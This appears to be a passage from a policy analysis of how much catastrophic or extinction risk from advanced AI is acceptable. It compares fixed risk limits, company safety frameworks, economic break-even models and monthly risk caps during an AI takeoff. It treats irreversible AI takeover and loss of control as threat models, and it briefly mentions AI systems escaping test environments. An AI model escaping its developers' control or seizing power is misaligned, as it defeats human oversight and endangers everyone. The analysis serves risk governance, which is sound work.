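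The most serious objection to applying such a limit to AI is that nobody could prove compliance with it. Showing by observation alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ would take about 3 million billion years without a catastrophe, over 200,000 times the age of the universe. The collider physicists could use the Moon's 4.5 billion years of exposure to cosmic rays as evidence, but their bounds on the risk over ten years still ranged only from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion. AI has no equivalent record, because nothing in nature resembles a misaligned AI system.

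A theoretical argument for safety is also limited, because it could contain a mistake. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then at least 1 in a billion per year, which is a million times Kent's limit.

Kent replies that critics should not give up so early. Industries already work with limits of 1 in a million, and he thinks more research before the collider started could have lowered the bounds on its risk considerably. If such a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently, society would have to reconsider it. For advanced AI, a limit that nobody can show they have met amounts to a ban. Kent's figure is more useful as a reminder of how much harm a small probability can represent than as a rule that a regulator could enforce. By contrast, one recent proposal for AI would cap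 the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a month, more than 100 trillion times Kent's figure.

Some people prefer to compare new dangers with natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might cause human extinction, so under this "asteroid test" an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year. Kent finds this unconvincing. Almost everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. The asteroid test gives a figure that people can understand, but AI developers would still find it hard to prove that they had met it.

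### The case for and against risk thresholds for AI

Because risk is hard to measure, regulators and AI companies mostly use compute and capability thresholds instead. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which specified safeguards become mandatory. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies and regulators should also define risk thresholds.

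Their main argument is that people care about harm, which depends not only on a model's abilities but also on who wants to misuse it and how well prepared society is. A capability threshold stays the same when hospitals and power companies become more resilient, but a risk threshold would take the improvement into account. Risk thresholds also use common units, such as deaths or dollars, so a company can avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a worse one. And a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see a high estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

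Koessler and colleagues, however, consider present estimates too unreliable to settle decisions. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. If an analyst halves each of four probabilities in a chain, the total becomes 16 times lower, yet a reviewer might not notice the change at any single step. Regulators could respond by having outside assessors judge only one step each.

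Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which AI abilities would exceed it. The company would base most decisions on these capability thresholds and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several. Similarly, under ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself when it is high or when they are uncertain about the risk. Relying mainly on capability thresholds is a reasonable compromise for AI, but a threshold derived from a poor risk model will be too high or too low, and may look more certain than the estimate behind it.

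*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set risk limits and that developers have to prove they are within them. Its illustrative threshold for widespread loss of control is 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't specify a period. If the threshold applies per year to the whole industry, the permitted risk over ten years is about 0.01 percent. If it applies to each model and companies release 100 models a year, the permitted risk over ten years is about 1 percent.

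A limit also has to specify which routes to harm it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. If an AI regulator set a separate limit of 1 in 100,000 for each route, a developer who found ten routes could comply with every limit and still create a total risk of about 1 in 10,000.

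### Company frameworks and the EU code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. Companies can define the thresholds by risk, by capability or in other ways, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advised companies and governments to include wide safety margins and to agree on the thresholds with people outside the industry.

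*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria derived from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median overall score was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated an acceptable probability of a given harm.

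OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm would make it stop. The companies' policies are least specific about loss of control and misalignment, the dangers closest to rogue AI. For misuse, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it had no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to attach risk acceptance criteria to its misalignment thresholds, which it called exploratory.

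These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good practices and a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also describe their criteria as aspirational, and their organisation, SaferAI, helped one of the 12 companies write its policy. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, but has since replaced the assessed policy, in February 2026. The absence of probabilities from the policies, however, doesn't depend on how they were scored.

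The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that follow it to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin, according to the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026). The margin should allow for the chance that the model may improve after the assessment, that testers may fail to bring out its full abilities, and that users may get round its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, halt deployment or withdraw the model.

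Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and an assessor thinks the true risk could be up to 30 times the best estimate. A safety margin that covers this uncertainty would allow the company to go ahead only if its best estimate was below 1 in 300,000 per year. But the code also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", and nobody can calculate a margin for those. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave out safety margins.

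The review also criticizes the many companies that consider only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. If each release may be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the risk can be about 2.6 times as high after 10 releases and 6.7 times as high after 20, even though every release passed the test. Ziosi and colleagues also note that companies judge each type of risk separately and rarely say how they would decide whether the total is acceptable.

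Competitors can also affect the baseline directly. Under the policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, both OpenAI and Anthropic could consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Each company might then relax its safeguards because the others had, which an absolute limit would not allow.

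### Who sets the limit

Aviation regulators set the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents and manufacturers have to comply, whereas AI companies currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies described a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none sought outside guidance on it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this on democratic grounds. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and who distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, harm is worse the more it falls on one person, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On a societal scale, only the total matters. Starr thought that democracies mix the two, while autocracies and armed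 forces rely too heavily on the societal scale. He also believed that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. They argue that these groups cite a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI quickly, especially by the military, with lower safety standards than nuclear engineers had to meet during the Cold War. They add that unreliable AI could leave the United States weaker than its rivals.

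Their criticism of arms-race reasoning is convincing, and policies that let a company lower its safeguards to match its competitors' show the problem clearly. Their criticism of existential risk is less convincing, because concern about extinction lowers safety standards only if people also assume that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. Kent, for example, uses the societal scale, adding up harm over the whole population, and arrives at a far stricter limit than any in nuclear power.

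Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. But a rogue AI built in one country could kill people in every other, and the developer's national regulator has no mandate from those people, most of whom cannot vote in its country. The UK nuclear regulator can protect the most exposed person by considering a hypothetical person who lives beside the plant, whereas a global catastrophe would expose nearly everyone.

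Regulators have sometimes tried to infer what the public would accept from the risks people already take. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the normal risks of everyday life. But people choose many everyday risks and get something in return. Someone who accepts the risk of driving to work has not agreed to the same risk from an AI system they never use.

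Asking people directly avoids that problem, but their answers may depend on how the question describes the risk. A 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction sounds much smaller than its expected loss of 8,000 lives a year. A good survey would give both descriptions. It would also need to ask, as Kent does, whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving a habitable planet to the survivors. People who answer yes place a high value on future generations, which in Kent's calculation makes the acceptable risk up to 10 million times lower.

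## Weighing the risk against the benefits of AI

A fixed limit on risk does not depend on how much people gain from the technology. Economists usually compare the risk with the benefit instead. Under this approach, developers should continue only as long as the expected benefit of going further exceeds the expected harm. In such calculations for AI, the acceptable chance of human extinction has ranged from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on the benefits AI is assumed to bring and whose interests are counted.

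### The break-even condition

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an advanced AI that speeds up economic growth but could kill everyone. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption per person while the AI runs, λ the yearly hazard of extinction, and y the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption.

Economists derive y from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. That is about six times average US consumption of $40,000, so y is about 6.

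Using the AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by g in all later years. It also brings a chance λ of losing those years, each worth y. The number of people and the number of later years appear on both sides and cancel out, which leaves the break-even condition

λ × y = g

If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, people with a y of 6 should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7 percent a year.

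The condition also follows from maximising expected welfare. Humanity survives T years with probability exp(−λT), and consumption grows over that time from c₀ to c = c₀exp(gT). Expected welfare is proportional to exp(−λT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c. It stops rising with T when λ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Since y is u(c) divided by c × u′(c), this is the same condition.

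As people get richer, y rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much. At some point they should therefore switch the AI off. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, that value falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3.

With a hazard of 1 percent a year, people should stop using the AI when y reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total chance of extinction is 4 percent. With a hazard of 2 percent a year, people should never switch the AI on, because the hazard times the starting value of y (2 × 6) is already more than 10.

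Jones calls the two hazard rates "completely made up", and the answer depends heavily on which is right. Hubinger's estimate implies a rate somewhere above 1 percent a year, so it is compatible both with using the AI for decades and with never starting. Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, gets a similarly abrupt result from a different model, in which the best policy on existential risk is either a ban or no regulation.

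### Why longer lives matter more than faster growth

In a second model, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction arises only once, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
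|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth adds so little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and a year of life today has a utility of 6, no amount of consumption can raise that utility above 7. After discounting, ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway, so the remaining gain justifies only a 7 percent risk.

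Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because each added year counts in full before discounting. Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so a life at constant utility is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years before the change and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67 after it. People could accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for that gain, even if they became no richer.

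The high figures therefore depend on a medical forecast, on people valuing distant years as much as the model assumes, and on how the model values population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and the model counts the additional people as a benefit of AI. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and values the extra people in three ways. The acceptable risk is 52, 36 or 8 percent, depending on which is used.

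### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger comes within 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the spending effectively reduces the risk.

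The full model includes how well safety spending works. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over the next decade. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

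For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones, in an interview with Stanford's business school, put optimal spending on AI risk at 1 percent of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

These results are stronger evidence for spending more on safety than for spending any particular amount. Nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk, and no one knows whether researchers and engineers could put hundreds of billions of dollars a year to good use. But the case for spending more doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk or on concern for future generations.

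### Whether to wait for safer AI

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now and live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately rather than never raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

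(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it drops to about 44 percent.

A patient can also postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. Suppose a launch now would kill everyone with probability p, and safety research shrinks p at a proportional rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

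p × (r + m₀) > m₀ − m₁

The right side counts the deaths that a safe superintelligence would prevent. On the left, p × r is the reduction in launch risk, and p × m₀ accounts for people who die while waiting but would have died from the launch anyway.

For a one-month wait, m₀ is about 0.21 percent and m₁ is close to zero. If research reduces the launch risk by a tenth each year, r is about 0.88 percent a month. At a launch risk of 20 percent, the left side is 0.22 percent and the right side is 0.20 percent, so waiting another month is slightly better than launching. At 15 percent, the left side falls to 0.16 percent and launching is better.

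Bostrom also describes an earlier model by Binder (2021), which weighs the risk of the launch against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. The same inequality applies if m₀ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and m₁ is zero. The table below sets m₀ at 0.1 percent for illustration. The delays in the last column come from Bostrom's paper, and the thresholds follow from the inequality.

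| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch now if risk is below: people alive today | Launch now if risk is below: survival of humanity | Best delay for people alive today, starting at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | None |
| 1% | 69% | 9% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.9% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.14% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.04% | 1.7 years |

The faster safety improves, the less risk people should accept today, because a short delay would make the launch much safer. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, somebody concerned with the survival of humanity should wait until the risk is about 20 times lower than the level somebody concerned only with people now alive should accept. The levels differ because some people now alive would die of old age during the wait, and those deaths don't threaten the species.

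Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends building the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. This plan assumes that a system can't cause a catastrophe before its developers release it, and the escapes from test environments cast doubt on that.

### Is the alternative never to build it?

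The 97 percent limit comes from comparing launching now with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. If waiting is possible and safety improves by at least 10 percent a year, the limit falls to 19 percent or less. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk is still falling.

Jones's simple model also assumes that the economy stops growing without AI. A follow-up, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024), adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With γ close to 1 and a hazard of 1 percent a year, this shortens the best period for using AI from 37 years to 15 and cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 percent. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly hazard by 5 or 10 percent. The pause reduced welfare in most cases because it delayed the benefits of AI, and it helped only when returns to consumption diminished slowly.

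Bostrom lists more than a dozen other ways a real pause could go wrong, including work moving to less careful countries or to secret military programmes, and a temporary pause becoming permanent. These are reasons to doubt that a given pause would make AI safer, but they do not make never building AI the right comparison. If a pause would not make AI safer, r is near zero and waiting gains little.

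### Do future generations count?

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, and this choice strongly affects the result. Suppose a launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and waiting a year reduces that to 9 percent. Launching now gives each living person 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years of life. Waiting gives about 1,243.5, because 2.5 percent of people die during the year. Waiting therefore loses 16.5 expected years per person, or 132 billion years for 8 billion people, so launching now is the better choice for them.

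But waiting also makes it 1 percentage point more likely that later generations exist. If those generations would live a total of more than 13.2 trillion years, the added chance of their existing outweighs the loss of 132 billion years, and people should wait. A population of today's size would reach that total in 1,650 years. In Kent's long future of 10¹⁷ lives, the gain from waiting is about 760,000 times the loss.

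Later generations add less to the calculation if the risk of extinction stays high. A summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that this continuing risk shrinks the future that people are trying to protect. At a risk of 1 percent a year, humanity could expect to last only about another century. Later generations dominate the calculation only if the danger eventually passes.

Giving the future more weight can even raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because rejecting AI would deny longer lives to every later generation. This result again assumes that the alternative is never having AI. If a safer AI could bring the same cures 20 years later, most of those generations would lose nothing from the delay.

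In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that giving full weight to all future people would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which no democratic government could impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. That seems right for spending, but such analysis is less reassuring as a guide to when to launch advanced AI, because an analysis limited to living people can recommend accepting a 10 percent risk of ending the human future.

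### Do the people at risk benefit, and have they agreed?

The break-even condition uses average growth, but everyone faces the extinction risk, however little they gain from AI. Someone whose consumption AI raises by only 2 percent a year should accept a hazard of up to 0.33 percent a year, and someone who gains nothing should accept none. The acceptable hazard also depends on how much a person already consumes. If γ is 2, y is 2.5 for a person with half the average US consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. If both get 10 percent growth, the poorer person should accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year and the richer one only 0.8 percent. Bostrom similarly finds that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch, but they gain only if the treatments reach them in time and at a price they can afford.

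The people who decide may also face different incentives from everyone else. In Gilson's interview, Jones describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each expects the others to continue and sees little point in slowing down alone. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China in a similar race. Standard investment theory predicts that extreme uncertainty will make both countries wait, but in the model the fear of being second pushes them to go ahead. A race may therefore lead to a level of risk that neither side would choose for its own population.

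The surgery comparison fails on consent, because a patient can refuse the operation. In *Full speed ahead*, a critical response to Bostrom, Häggström points out that Anthropic's chief executive has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström, who is 58, lives to 65. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it would leave their expected remaining years unchanged. Adjusting the model for this caution lowers the acceptable risk but doesn't give anyone the right to refuse it. The UK nuclear industry's limit on individual risk protects each person more directly.

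People may also want things that life expectancy does not measure. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic says the calculation has "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply accepts that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, but defends the focus on existing people as one part of a wider moral view, to be studied separately first. That is a fair way to do research, but it means nobody should quote the 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk.

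### Where the gap with fixed limits comes from

Jones's condition allows an extinction risk of 1.7 percent a year, while Kent's limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, 17 trillion times lower. The gap comes from Jones's premise that everyone at risk receives a benefit large enough to make up for the risk. Future generations do not explain the gap, since both figures count only people now alive.

Under that premise, doubling the number of people at risk also doubles the benefit, so population cancels out of the break-even condition. Kent holds the benefit fixed as the number at risk grows from about five people to six billion, which makes the limit about a billion times stricter. The remaining factor of roughly 17,000 arises because Kent starts from the 1 in a million limit for people near radioactive waste, who gain little from it, while Jones starts from people whose incomes grow by 10 percent a year.

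A developer that uses the break-even method to justify even a 1 percent risk has to show that the benefits would reach billions of people who are not its customers, and that a safer, slower route would not bring them the same benefits.

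## Time horizons and limits on risk per month

A developer that defends a 1 percent risk of catastrophe also has to say what period the 1 percent covers. Otherwise, it could always meet the limit by choosing a short enough period. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave the example of a cap that would let each company create at most 1 percent existential risk per month. Other estimates and limits cover a year, five years, a decade or the time until 2070. The table shows the total risk over ten years if a company used all of a 1 percent limit.

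| Period of the 1 percent limit | Where this period is in use | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | AI Futures Project's example cap | 70% |
| One year | UK nuclear limits | 9.6% |
| Five years | Delphi panel's forecasts | 2% |
| Ten years | Hubinger's estimate | 1% |
| To 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate and the bowtie study | 0.2% |

A fixed end date causes a further problem, because the period it covers gets shorter every year. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the risk from 2026 to 2070 is 4.3 percent, but the risk from 2060 to 2070 is only 1 percent, although AI has become no safer. A company over a limit of 2 percent "by 2070" could therefore comply just by waiting.

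The AI Futures Project uses a takeoff period that begins and ends at milestones in AI capability rather than on fixed dates. This period follows the danger more closely than calendar dates do, but nobody knows how long the takeoff will last. Gan cites forecasts from the project whose medians range from 9 to 18 months and whose 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. At a total hazard of 1 percent a month, the cumulative risk is 9 percent for a takeoff of 9 months and 84 percent for one of 15.5 years.

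### A permanent activity or one dangerous transition

Yearly limits suit activities that society means to continue indefinitely. A nuclear regulator can apply the same limit every year because people can investigate an accident and change the other plants. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so its total probability matters more than its yearly probability. Since even a small constant hazard adds up, a permanent activity can stay within a fixed total only if its hazard keeps falling. For example, a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years gives a total risk of 13 percent over all future time.

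For a single dangerous transition, a budget for the total risk makes more sense. Suppose a company could develop a system in one year with an 8 percent risk, or over five years with a 3 percent risk each year. A yearly limit of 5 percent forbids the fast route and permits the slow one, despite its total risk of 14 percent. A total budget of 10 percent permits only the fast route, which has the lower total risk. But a budget works only if the danger ends. If a hazard of 1 percent a year continued indefinitely, the company would use up a 10 percent budget in ten and a half years and then have to shut its systems down.

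The choice therefore depends on what causes the danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a single event. The paper treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, because afterwards either a catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence could prevent others.

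An average over a long period can also understate the risk during a short transition. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100, which averages about 0.04 percent a year, but if all the risk falls within one decade, the yearly rate in that decade is 0.3 percent. To account for this when estimating a yearly rate for a "time of perils", *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adjusts the tournament's pandemic forecasts for the chance that extinction or transformative AI ends that period early.

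### The arithmetic of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests the monthly cap as one of four ways to slow down American AI companies. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a ban on using the newest models to do AI research. The project considers the risk cap the best option if the government could run it well, because a company could move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap.

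In the project's worked example, risk caps lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from the 75 percent of an 18-month, full-speed takeoff to about 40 percent, while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project puts the average at roughly 1 percent per company per month. Converting the 40 percent to a cumulative hazard gives a way to check this:

- The total for the takeoff is −ln(1 − 0.40) = 0.511.
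- The share of each of the three companies is 0.170.
- Spread over 18 months, that is 0.95 percent a month.

The figure is right if the takeoff still lasts 18 months, but the caps are meant to slow it down. The project thinks the United States could accept a delay of about a year. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, keeping the total risk to 40 percent would limit each of three companies to 0.57 percent a month. If each used the full 1 percent, the total risk would be 59 percent.

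A cap per company also allows more total risk as more companies join the race. Over 18 months, a fourth company at 1 percent a month would raise the total from 42 to 51 percent. The 1 percent is also an average, and the project would set the monthly maximum above it because it expects the early months to be safer than the later ones. If companies used the maximum every month, the total risk would be well above 40 percent.

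The project calls the cap "enormously high" compared with the limits in aviation. It based the cap on what the United States could achieve alone, and would relax it if China sped up. The cap is thus a target for reducing risk during a race, not evidence that anyone finds a 40 percent risk acceptable.

Assessors would also need to agree on when a takeover has happened. A billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but by then governments might have lost the power to respond. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to define.

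### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan uses this example to test whether a government could make two promises at once. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The other is a deadline that requires each level of AI capability to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up.

In the model, an AI company moving at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. As a result, half of the progress in an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months.

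The danger has two parts. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in the world, so it grows with every month the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties, so it depends on how far capability advances and not on how long that takes. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

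Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged. A slowdown therefore reduces the risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset the added state hazard. If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown that uses the full 12 months raises the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

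Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan works backwards from the project's 40 percent risk. Gan represents the risk caps as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with the usual amount of safety research. For the risk to fall from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months of research then reduce the cumulative hazard of the takeoff from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

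### Can a government keep both promises?

The feasibility test compares the time needed for safety research with the time available:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.
2. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The final hazard is about 57 times higher.
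3. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.
4. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, before rounding.
5. The government has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay.

On this test, a policy can therefore keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), but not below that level. With the AI Futures Project's 1 percent per company instead of 1.6 percent, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 19 months.

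The test is generous because a company that spent everything on safety research would never finish the final model. Gan therefore also constructs a workable policy. For the first 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and then it repeats the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can follow the same path with one eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Under this policy the company keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model does not show whether any policy would let it do so.

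| Policy | Productivity of safety research, relative to the assumed value | Risk of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research first, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research first, then spare computing power shared with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

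Comparing 8 percent with 75 percent slightly understates the benefit, because the risk at full speed would exceed 75 percent if safety research were less productive. The 13 percent loss depends heavily on the period measured. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months, so they lose everything over two years. The loss over five years looks small because AI services are worth far more after the takeoff than before it. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, customers would wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of five-year services.

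### What a monthly ceiling guarantees

The low risks in Gan's results come mainly from the safety research rather than the ceiling itself. A company that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a cumulative hazard of 1.48, or a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until the end.

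Gan points out that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit total risk directly. To guarantee a risk of at most 8 percent, the three companies together could use at most 0.083 of cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff. That averages 0.09 percent per company per month over 30 months, about a tenth of the AI Futures Project's figure. A company could use more in one month if it used less in another.

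A monthly ceiling can also raise the total risk when safety research is weak, because a company may spend much longer at a slightly lower hazard. If research is half as productive as assumed and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, enforcing the ceiling delays development by 25 months and raises the risk to about 82 percent. If weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous, which seems more natural, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88 percent. In both cases, the ceiling pushes development past the 12-month deadline.

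Gan and the AI Futures Project also disagree about when to slow down. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is best. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing after about month 16 usually adds risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to make safer. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when stronger AI systems can help with safety research. If Gan's model assumes that this research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause moves to month 9. Even then, the risk is only 3 percentage points lower than with an immediate pause.

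### How far the results depend on judgments

The figures of 18 months, 75 percent, 40 percent, three companies and a year of delay all come from one example that the AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that Ryan Greenblatt also gave 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. But Gan also cites much lower estimates, including 25 percent by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

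Lower risk estimates do not change Gan's feasibility result, because the model's ceiling falls in proportion, but they would make it much easier for a government with a fixed ceiling to keep its promises. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, the final hazard would be about 4 times the ceiling instead of 57 times, and the minimum research time would fall from 17 months to about 6.

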